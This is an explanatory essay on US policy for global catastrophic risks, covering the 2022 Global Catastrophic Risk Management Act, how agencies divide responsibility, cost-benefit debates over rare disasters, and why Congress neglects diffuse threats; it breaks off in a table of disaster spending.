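# Governing global catastrophic risk: laws, bills and proposals for a dedicated risk body

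## What global catastrophic risks are and who handles them in the US government

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could seriously damage human civilization worldwide. Nuclear war is the standard example. Others are a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, the impact of a large asteroid, a supereruption (a volcanic eruption larger than any modern society has lived through), an abrupt change in the climate, and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence. Governments mostly handle these risks one at a time, through departments with many other duties. Since the early 2000s some scholars, and later some legislators, have argued that someone in government should be responsible for all of them. In the United States, this argument led to the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act), which requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)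 and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess such risks and plan for their consequences.

### Definitions in law and in scholarship

The Act's definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Neither definition sets a numerical threshold.

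Congress also defined the causes of these risks, which it called "global catastrophic and existential threats", but more loosely. A threat qualifies if it could bring about "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the damage would stay within the United States. Read literally, the definition could make a collapse of the American power grid a global catastrophic threat even if it posed no global catastrophic risk. The statute's examples are the six hazards above, except that AI appears only under the general heading of emerging technologies. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, the study that the research organization RAND wrote for DHS to meet the Act's requirements, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) took that heading to mean AI and synthetic biology.

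Scholars usually define existential risk differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the pattern in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called only those that were both global and terminal "existential". Such a risk could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore covers more than extinction. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable because humanity could recover from it, but one that never ended would be terminal. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and a paper for the UN's disaster-reduction office also include both extinction and an irreversible loss of human prospects.

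Some authors define the broader category of global catastrophe by a threshold. In a 2008 book they edited, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would certainly count and that one with 10,000 deaths would not, but they left the range in between vague. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, treated the upper figures as the working definition. According to Patrick and Evanoff's *Averting Global Catastrophe*, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, set a much higher threshold in 2016, the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. With some eight billion people alive today, that is about 800 million deaths, or eighty times the 10 million in the 2008 book.

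Numerical thresholds also have problems. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody intends to count them as global catastrophic risks. The threshold works only if one also assumes a new event with a sudden start, and that assumption tends to exclude slow damage such as climate change. The RAND team therefore used the threshold together with other measures, including the stability of governments.

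These differences determine how much work a government body would have. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 20 to 40 million people (Wiener 2005, in *Book Reviews*), well above the 10-million threshold but far below a tenth of the world's population, then around 1.8 billion. A body using the lower threshold would have to plan for a repeat of 1918, including vaccines and hospital care, and would overlap heavily with the health department. With the higher threshold, it could leave ordinary influenza alone and concentrate on engineered pathogens. The wording of the 2022 Act suggests the broader role, since its list of examples begins with "severe global pandemics".

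Bostrom and Ord count a worldwide dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow as an existential catastrophe, but US law does not, because the human species survives. It might still count as a setback to civilization, but none of the statute's examples suggest it, and disaster planners would be an odd group to study it. A body that adopted Bostrom's definition would have to watch for political dangers as well as physical ones.

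### Prevention, preparedness, response and recovery

Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely. Preparedness is work done beforehand so that people suffer less if one happens anyway. Response covers the rescue, food, medicine and emergency power of the first days and weeks, and recovery is the rebuilding afterwards. American officials use these terms somewhat differently. OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* lists the five "mission areas" of the National Preparedness Goal, a 2015 DHS document, as prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. In the Goal, "preparedness" covers all five and "prevention" means only stopping terrorist attacks, so an arms-control negotiator and a FEMA planner can easily mean different things by the same word.

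Willis and colleagues at RAND list the available measures for each hazard, and those for prevention have almost nothing in common. For asteroids, they are early detection and an attempt at deflection in space. For nuclear war, they are lower tensions and fewer weapons. For supervolcanoes, the team found only speculative ideas and no credible way to stop an eruption. The measures for limiting harm and for recovery are much more alike. Evacuation and supplies to keep survivors alive are listed for asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war. This overlap is the practical basis of the all-hazards approach, in which a government manages many catastrophic risks through shared assessment, planning and response. The approach fits AI poorly. The team marked response and recovery as not applicable for AI because the pathways to disaster are too uncertain to plan around.

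State and local governments lead the response to most American disasters. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, quotes the principle as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported". This is partly because the Constitution leaves states the general power to protect public health and safety, and partly because states and localities employ most of the police officers, firefighters and health workers. When a disaster is too big for a state, its governor normally asks the president for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and FEMA then sends money and coordinates help. Federal agencies take a more active part in responding to cyberattacks.

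This arrangement depends on people and supplies being available outside the disaster area. A hurricane leaves more than 40 states untouched, but a nuclear war or a worldwide harvest failure might affect every state, and foreign suppliers would be short at the same time.

### Who is responsible for each hazard

Federal agencies divide responsibility for global catastrophic risks by expertise. In *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, an August 2022 opinion article for the defense news site Breaking Defense, former members of Congress Brad Carson and Mike Rogers assigned pandemics to the Department of Health and Human Services, asteroids to NASA and arms control to the State Department. They also credited the Pentagon with growing expertise in emerging technology. The 2022 Act's list of officials whom DHS must involve covers much of the rest.

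| Hazard | Lead agency | What it does, and who else has a large part |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | NASA | Tracks objects and studies deflection; FEMA would handle evacuation and relief |
| Pandemics | Department of Health and Human Services | Prepares medical defenses; the State Department works with other countries |
| Nuclear war | No single lead | The Pentagon deters attack, the State Department negotiates limits, the Energy Department maintains the warheads, FEMA plans for the aftermath |
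| Supervolcanoes | US Geological Survey, in the Interior Department | Monitors volcanoes and issues warnings; FEMA would handle relief |
| Abrupt climate change | No single lead | The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration observes the climate; the Environmental Protection Agency administers the Clean Air Act |
| AI | No single lead | The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, works on standards and testing; the Pentagon and DHS study threats |

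Even when one agency clearly leads, its expertise may cover only the start of a catastrophe. The Geological Survey can warn of an eruption, but the worst effects of a very large one could come from a colder climate and failed harvests, which are far outside its expertise. The Act's list of sixteen entries, from the national security adviser to the Secretary of Transportation, does not include the Secretary of Agriculture, though DHS may add others as it sees fit.

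Carson and Rogers wrote in 2022 that no administration had ever comprehensively assessed the hazards. The National Security Council staff in the White House can call the departments together on any subject, but its work follows the president's priorities and the week's crises. The Act directed DHS and FEMA to coordinate an assessment every ten years, but that does not by itself create a permanent staff.

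The OECD's case study found no office in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responsible for assessing risk across all of homeland security, which includes other federal departments, the states and private companies. A team at the department's cybersecurity agency does this only for critical infrastructure. One official told the OECD that leaders hesitate to take responsibility for a new risk without new resources, because they would be blamed for a failure. The evidence is thin, since the study relied on published documents and interviews with one DHS official and one FEMA official in the autumn of 2024. But the incentive the official described is plausible, and it matters most for hazards that no office is yet responsible for.

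### How Congress assigns a duty and pays for it

The House and the Senate each divide their work among committees, and a bill normally goes first to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. Members there can amend it and send it on, or let it die. No committee clearly has jurisdiction over catastrophic risk as a whole. Under *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the DHS assessment goes to four committees: Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in the Senate, Transportation and Infrastructure in the House, and Armed Services in both. The first two oversee FEMA. The list omits the committees that handle public health and civilian space programs, although the assessment must cover pandemics and asteroids.

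Congress also authorizes and funds programmes separately. An authorization creates a duty or programme in law and may name a sum for it, but the funds come from an appropriation, which different committees write. For example, in a 2006 provision in the same chapter of the Code, Congress authorized FEMA's operating budget for 2008 at 1.1 times what the agency had received for 2007, with increases of 10 percent in each of the next two years. The amount authorized for 2010 was therefore 1.1³, or about 1.33, times the 2007 amount. FEMA could not spend any of this money until Congress appropriated it. Similarly, an agency can have a legal duty to assess risks that could end civilization but no budget line for that work.

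Congress has passed the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than six decades, while most stand-alone bills never reach a final vote. Sponsors of small measures therefore try to attach them to it. The 2022 Act became law this way on December 23, 2022, as one subtitle of a defense act thousands of pages long. But a few senior negotiators settle the defense bill's final text, mostly in private, and can trim a measure to avoid a fight.

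### From Posner's "Catastrophe" to the bills of 2022

The idea of a government body for these risks owes much to Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. His *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) examined four dangers: asteroid impact, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism, and a hypothetical particle accelerator accident that would destroy the Earth. The remedies Wiener lists include a catastrophe review for new science projects and international agencies for the environment and for bioweapons. A reviewer in Slate's *Risky Business* added a "science court" of experts and a federal board with power to forbid research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival. The reviewer thought few of the proposals had a realistic chance in America.

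Posner also proposed a center for catastrophic-risk assessment and response, the closest precursor to the later bills. The Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) described it as the nearest Posner came to correcting the bad incentives that had prevented preparation. The center would study risks and plan for them, while the research board could stop a scientist from running an experiment. The 2022 legislation took up only the study and planning.

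The law professor Edward Parson (2007) accepted in *The Big One* that all four risks deserved more effort, but doubted that one framework could guide the response to them. Dealing with asteroids mainly requires public spending on telescopes and deflection. Eliminating the accelerator risk requires society to give up a line of research, climate change requires regulation of the whole energy economy, and defense against bioterrorism involves a tradeoff between security and civil liberties. Parson also noted that Posner used the word "catastrophe" for anything from a 20 percent loss of world output to the destruction of the planet. His objection is weaker against a single office that compares the four risks and points out gaps without running the response to any of them, though such an office would depend on other agencies to act.

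Over the following decade, the subject gained funding and institutions. Patrick and Evanoff trace much of this growth to people who made fortunes in technology, such as Elon Musk, who gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded a research centre at Cambridge. Official interest came later. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range forecasts for the US government, had published its *Global Trends* series since the late 1990s but did not discuss existential risk until the 2021 edition, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic.

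Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, and Representatives Michael McCaul and Dina Titus introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate bill called for an interagency committee, a standing group of senior officials from several departments. In September 2022 the law professor Michael Livermore instead proposed changing an existing process, regulatory review, in which the White House weighs the costs and benefits of new rules. Livermore argued that reviewers wait for an agency to propose something, so they never consider a risk that no agency takes up.

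The Senate bill's definition of global catastrophic risk, as Carson and Rogers quoted it, covered events that could "harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. The version enacted as part of the defense act leaves out "destroy" and assigns the coordinating work to DHS and FEMA.

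## Whether preparing for rare catastrophes is worth its cost

The Senate committee that sent the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* to the floor did not try to show that the bill was worth its cost. In its report, the committee repeated the National Intelligence Council's view that unlikely disasters can be expensive to prepare for, but gave no figure for the benefits. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what agencies would spend on carrying out the bill. Economists would normally start with expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, which puts rare and common disasters on the same scale. In an example from the law professor Cass Sunstein, described in a City Journal review of his book, a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50 percent chance of 200 both come to 100 expected deaths, so the first deserves no less attention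 than the second.

### The expected-loss calculation

Suppose every year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that would kill a tenth of the 335 million people in the United States, or 33.5 million people. The expected loss is 33.5 million divided by 10,000, or 3,350 deaths a year, although in nearly every year no one would die from such an event.

To compare those deaths with the cost of a programme, US agencies use the value of a statistical life. It is based on how people value small changes in their own risk of death, not on the price of a particular person. Economists estimate it from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, or by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The Department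 of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025.

The table applies that figure to the example, and then to the same event at a probability of 1 in a million.

| | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 3,350 | 33.5 |
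| Value of the expected loss | $47.6 billion a year | $476 million a year |
| Value of cutting the risk by 1 percent | $476 million a year | $4.8 million a year |

A programme that costs $50 million a year and cuts the risk by 1 percent returns more than nine dollars for each dollar spent in the first column, but only about ten cents in the second. Officials can't learn from experience which column they are in, because in both cases a century would most likely pass without the event.

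A small office is easier to justify than a large programme. One that cost $5 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about a hundredth of 1 percent in the first column, or about 1 percent in the second. But an office that only writes assessments lowers the risk only if other agencies act on them.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, made a calculation like this for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They counted only events that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such an event at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. Their argument then runs as follows:

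1. A package of preventive measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for defenses against pandemics.
2. The package would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
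4. At $7 million per death, the low end of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, and the government discounted it at 7 percent a year, it would be worth $646 billion today.

The package is therefore worth its cost even under Shulman and Thornley's deliberately unfavorable assumptions. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per death prevented and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

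The weakest step is the second. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This judgment may well be right, but they offer no measurement to support it. On their cautious figures, the package must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even, which leaves little room for error. The step also depends on the starting risk. If the true risk were a tenth of what they assume, the package would have to eliminate about a third of it to break even.

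About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Those years alone are worth about $517 billion, more than the package costs, so the argument doesn't depend on people who don't yet exist. Longtermist arguments differ mainly in that they rely on concern for how humanity's distant future goes. Ord's case in *The Precipice* is partly longtermist, because it appeals to the loss of everything humanity might have become, but Ord also appeals to what the living owe past generations.

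Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, expressed the underlying ethics as an equation. The expected value of an action is the sum of P × V over all its possible consequences, where P is the probability of a consequence and V is the welfare it brings, added up across all places and times. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can reduce the weight of distant welfare, but they set it at 1, so that a life in a million years counts as much as a life today. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so on this view the deaths of everyone now alive would be a small part of the loss from extinction.

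Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because a loss that large would justify almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that took the argument seriously might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization, and voters would remove it. They say Posner had noticed something like this implication in *Catastrophe*, which was also a precedent for their own use of cost-benefit analysis. They criticize a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny, later the head of RAND, for a subtler version of the problem. Matheny counted future people when calculating the cost of saving a life, then compared that cost with the thresholds governments use for people alive now. A government that funded everything passing this mixed test would spend far more than most citizens would accept.

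Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures are worthwhile by both standards and later ones add less. Suppose that safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and that early detection would halve the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe. If each chance starts at 10 percent, the combined risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would reduce it by half a percentage point, and adding early detection would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. The logic is sound and the claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The numbers are invented for illustration, as are the positions of the measures on the graph comparing the two policies.

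Refuges for survivors are the main exception, since they would save few people now alive but might prevent human extinction. Shulman and Thornley propose funding refuges according to how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If that were $5 per American, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

### Uncertain probabilities and the dismal theorem

Officials often need to know only whether a risk is above some level, so a rough probability can be enough. The common objection that the probabilities are guesses, and that any expected loss calculated from them is also a guess, is only partly right. In the earlier example, the $50 million programme pays for itself if the yearly probability is higher than about 1 in 95,000. An official who thinks 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely to be right should use the average, about 1 in 20,000, which is still above that level.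 The uncertainty about how much a measure would reduce the risk can be just as large, though, and advocates tend to discuss it less.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the difficulty is more fundamental for some catastrophes. His "dismal theorem" concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, the probability of extreme outcomes falls so quickly that an analyst can ignore everything beyond some point with little error, while in a fat tail it falls more slowly.

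Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, began with a bell curve whose spread an analyst has to estimate from a limited number of observations. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into Student's t, a distribution with a fat tail. Weitzman then added the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. As disasters get larger in this model, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises exponentially, so the product of the two grows without limit. Taken literally, the model implies that society should give up an unlimited amount today to have slightly more after the disaster.

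Weitzman, who didn't take the infinity literally, removed it by putting a floor under consumption. The floor depends on λ (lambda), the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own end, which is like the value of a statistical life but for a civilization. With his preferred setting for risk aversion, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. If λ is 100, roughly the usual figure for one person, the analyst has to consider disasters that destroy up to 99 percent of consumption; if λ is 1,000, up to 99.9 percent. Under the theorem, the expected value rises without limit as λ does, so the answer can depend mostly on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

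William Nordhaus thought that the theorem needed very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) used a simpler model. Let c be consumption after a disaster. Near zero, the probability of ending up at c is proportional to c^k, and an extra dollar there is worth c^−α, where α measures aversion to risk. The expected value of an extra dollar is found by adding up the product, c^(k−α), over all values of c near zero, and it is finite whenever α is less than k + 1. A fat tail therefore produces the dismal result only if it is very fat (a small k) or people are extremely averse to risk (a large α).

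Nordhaus then estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimates were mostly around 4, though for falls of more than 70 percent he got about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. If k is 3, α would have to be at least 4, but Weitzman used 2. This evidence is useful for national disasters but less so for global ones, because when Liberia's economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid.

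Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroid impacts, they would increase the expected loss without changing what a government should do. This point matters more for a risk body than the dispute over the size of k, because its staff would have to ask how much each measure reduces the worst outcomes.

Weitzman accepted that many questions remained open, and warned against both abandoning cost-benefit analysis and continuing to use it unchanged. But he rejected the habit of treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. Most of Nordhaus's criticism does not refute that position, and Nordhaus agreed that analysts should pay careful attention to extreme events.

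### Tiny probabilities and limited budgets

If a large enough harm can justify any expense, the whole budget would go to whoever describes the worst disaster. Nordhaus gave the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss from a collision is infinite, society should pay even when the chance of one is 1 in 10^20.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it puts a finite value on each death. At $14.2 million each, the deaths of all 335 million Americans come to about $4,800 trillion, so eliminating a 1 in 10 billion chance of that loss is worth about $480,000. The problem returns if the analysis includes a vast future population. Baum and Barrett compare saving one life for certain with a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing human extinction. If only the eight billion people now alive are counted, the second option saves 0.8 expected lives,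 slightly fewer than the first. Including future generations seems to make the second option far better, but Baum and Barrett think even this isn't settled, since a single death can also have effects that last indefinitely.

Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a measure the best use of the money. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each expected American death avoided, well below the $14.2 million at which the Transportation Department values preventing a death. If the package reduced the risk by only a tenth as much as they assume, the cost would be $22 million, and the government could save more lives for the same money on the roads, where about 41,000 Americans die each year. Some measures in the package may also be poor value even if the package as a whole is worth its cost. A planner should therefore test each measure separately, counting only the benefit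 it adds to the others.

Baum and Barrett suggest ranking measures by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar. If every catastrophe on the list is about equally bad, the planner doesn't need to know how bad they are, because multiplying every entry by the same number doesn't change the ranking. The planner can use the ranking to choose measures within a fixed budget, but not to decide how large the budget should be.

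### The discount rate

Governments give less weight to later benefits, partly because money could earn a return in the meantime and partly because people prefer to have things sooner. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a benefit ten years away loses about half its value, compared with about a quarter at 3 percent. For Shulman and Thornley's package, the lower rate raises the cautious estimate of its benefits from $646 billion to about $945 billion, and its benefits exceed its cost at either rate.

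Over longer periods, the discount rate can decide whether preparing is worth the cost. A benefit of $1 billion a century from now is worth about $52 million today at 3 percent, and just over $1 million at 7 percent, so an asteroid defense that would be ready in 2126 could look worthwhile only at the lower rate. Discounting therefore barely weakens the case for reducing risks in the next few years, but it gives almost no weight to the distant generations on whom longtermist arguments depend, which is why Baum and Barrett's choice not to discount matters so much. Weitzman thought that for climate change the fat tail could matter more than the choice of rate. His model supports this if λ is very large, but nobody can measure λ.

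### Precaution and its limits

Sunstein offers a different rule for cases where officials can't assign probabilities at all, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that governments may need this rule when they lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough. He wrote in the earlier *Laws of Fear* that maximin matters most in regulation when the possible outcomes are extremely bad.

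The rule doesn't require the probabilities that critics of expected loss complain about. But officials who follow it must ignore probabilities even when they know something about them, and it can justify spending any amount to avoid a remote possibility, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example. Complete ignorance is also rare. Astronomers, for example, know enough about asteroid orbits and past impacts to say that a very large collision is extremely unlikely in any one century.

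Precautions can also cause disasters. Sunstein (2007), in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, insists on counting what people lose from precautions as well as from inaction. For example, the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) observed that more laboratories are handling dangerous pathogens, partly in response to the risk of pandemics, and that this makes an accidental release more likely. It also noted that the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed about 700,000 people, may have started with a laboratory accident or a botched vaccine trial. Maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst case, can't settle whether to build another such laboratory, since either choice could end in a deadly pandemic. Officials still have to estimate which choice is more likely to lead to one. Maximin is most useful for choosing between options that cost about the same, when only one of them leaves a catastrophe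 possible.

### Comparing COVID-19 with the cost of prevention

Supporters of the 2022 bill often cited the pandemic to make their case. In a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Portman said COVID-19 had shown that the country faced deadly risks it was not prepared for. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* said COVID-19 had cost the United States over $16 trillion, while the White House wanted "merely $65 billion" to help prevent the next pandemic.

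The $16 trillion figure is an estimate from autumn 2020, when the economists Cutler and Summers added a forecast of lost output to the value of deaths and illness in *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*. The Institute for Progress' *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) repeated the calculation with better data and again reached a central figure of about $16 trillion, although the amounts that made up the total were very different.

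| Loss, in trillions of dollars | Cutler and Summers | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Lasting illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental health | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| Disrupted schooling | not counted | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Relief spending (real cost) | not counted | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Total | about 16 | about 10 to 22 |

The totals agree largely by coincidence, because the economy recovered much faster than forecasters in 2020 had expected, while deaths and mental illness turned out worse. In the later estimate, lost output is only about an eighth of the total, and most of the rest is the dollar value of harm to health. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts such harm, but the $16 trillion is not money that taxpayers would have saved.

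The larger problem is that the comparison weighs the plan's price against the full cost of a past pandemic, without accounting for the probability of another one or the share of the damage the plan would prevent. The White House assumed a pandemic like COVID-19 every 20 years, which makes the expected loss $800 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put the observed frequency closer to one a century, which lowers the expected loss to $160 billion a year.

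Even at the lower frequency, the expected loss over ten years is $1.6 trillion, so the $65.3 billion plan would break even if it averted about 4 percent of that loss. If a future pandemic cost only $5 trillion, the Institute for Progress' lower bound, the plan would have to avert about 13 percent. That seems achievable, because the plan aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat, and the first COVID-19 vaccines took 314 days. The advocates' ratio of 250 to 1 is meaningless as a rate of return, but their conclusion holds for pandemics even under much less favorable assumptions.

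The word "prevent" also overstates what the plan would do. About $41 billion was for vaccines, treatments and tests, which limit a pandemic once it has begun. Only $2 billion was for laboratory safety and stopping biological weapons. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* conceded that funding alone would not fix a sluggish Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or make agencies coordinate, which is an argument for the kind of body the 2022 bill proposed.

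The comparison gives much weaker support to preparing for other hazards. Analysts can count past pandemics and estimate how often they occur, but no one can do that for a nuclear war that kills billions or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Advocates also chose their example after the event. In 2018 the same argument would have rested on a forecast, as it still does for every catastrophe that hasn't happened.

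Congress did not fund the plan on anything like the proposed scale. The White House had hoped to start with $15 billion from a budget bill, according to Boston University's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*. Shulman and Thornley write that a later version of the bill included $2.7 billion for preventing pandemics, and that lawmakers removed this money before the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

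## Why legislatures neglect diffuse, unlikely threats

Congress turned down most of the White House's $65 billion pandemic plan while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of Americans a month, although the plan was probably worth its cost. Scholars explain such decisions in several ways. Countries hope that others will pay, the people who would benefit don't lobby, elections come too soon to reward long-term planning, and people have no memory of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Congress's own committees and budget rules add to the problem. A dedicated risk body could help with some of these obstacles but would do little about others.

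### Free-riding between countries

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good. If one country deflects an asteroid, every other country is safe too, whether or not it helped pay. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of such goods, because each member gains by letting the others pay.

Suppose a measure would save an expected 1,000 lives, spread evenly over the world's eight billion people. About 42 of them would be American. The Transportation Department values each death avoided at $14.2 million, so the measure would be worth about $600 million to the United States. On that basis, the country should refuse to pay more than $600 million on its own, even though the world would gain far more. New Zealand could expect to save less than one life.

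Climate policy is the usual evidence of this neglect. Sekeris (2015), in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons*, points to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set modest goals and left out the biggest polluters, and to the collapse of the Copenhagen talks in 2009. But countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Wiener's 2005 review of Posner cites that treaty and the US Clean Air Act as cases that Olson's theory failed to predict, unless both laws were really favors to special interests. To deter free-riding, the Montreal Protocol's members also agreed to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

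Free-riding explains the inaction of small countries better than that of the United States. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures passed a cost-benefit test that counted only American lives, so by their figures the United States should fund it even if no other country contributes. Free-riding also matters more for some hazards than others. One rich country can search for asteroids on everyone's behalf, but a pathogen can escape from a careless laboratory in any country, and American spending at home would not prevent that.

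### Beneficiaries who don't lobby

A farmer who has lost a crop knows which program pays compensation and has good reason to defend it, but the people who would survive because of a better pandemic defense don't know who they are. Most live abroad and can't vote in American elections, and some have not been born. Olson's argument also applies to them, since each would gain too little from lobbying to justify the effort.

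Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues at Johns Hopkins interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries about biological catastrophes for *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (2019). They then studied how scientists had raised the alarm about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. The team concluded that people put off acting when they think harm will come rarely, in the distant future or to people far away. Much of the world had assumed that a nuclear war would endanger only the two superpowers, until researchers showed that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet. Climate campaigners had a harder time because the worst effects fall on countries with little political or economic influence.

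The team's remedy is to stress what a measure would do for people now. Laboratories and hospitals that could cope with an extreme pandemic would also help with ordinary outbreaks, which gives officials a reason to pay for them that doesn't depend on the extreme case. The drawback is that this approach favors measures with the most everyday benefits over those with almost none, such as a sealed refuge meant to keep a few survivors alive.

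Some protective measures have a lobby because companies sell them. Vaccine makers stood to gain from the White House plan, but few companies would profit much from the far smaller sum it included for laboratory safety and stopping biological weapons. Lobbying may not explain the difference in funding, since vaccines are expensive to develop. Still, a government that waits for organized groups to demand protection will probably hear more about products than about rules.

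### Elections and the reward for relief

A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 2 percent chance of happening during a House member's two-year term, 4 percent during a president's term and 6 percent during a senator's. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the chance during a president's term falls to 0.04 percent. A politician who ignores such a risk will almost certainly leave office before anyone notices, but could lose votes at the next election by raising taxes to reduce it.

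In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward preparation. They combined records for the roughly 3,100 US counties on votes for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004, federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, and damage from events such as storms, floods and earthquakes. Relief spending was mostly direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning.

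Their regression predicted the party's share of a county's vote from relief spending, preparedness spending, damage and its share at the previous election. It included a separate constant for each county and each election year, which removes national swings and lasting differences between counties. The estimates therefore depend on whether the party did better in a county when spending there rose more than elsewhere.

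An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When Healy and Malhotra separated relief by recipient, they found that only payments to individuals won votes. Grants for clearing a town's debris did not, which fits the argument about scattered beneficiaries.

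Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness separately, by comparing the damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1 percent more reduced later damage by about 0.105 percent. Nationally, an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million of damage in a single cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The benefits continue in later cycles, though levees and equipment wear out. They put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar, assuming 6 percent depreciation and 4 percent interest a year.

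The $15 figure is imprecise. The standard error they report gives a 95 percent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle return. The $15 figure is also an average, and they warn that the next project would return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. But preparedness pays for itself even at the bottom of the range, and the government was doing very little of it.

| Election | Relief per person in the three years before | Preparedness per person in the three years before |
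|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
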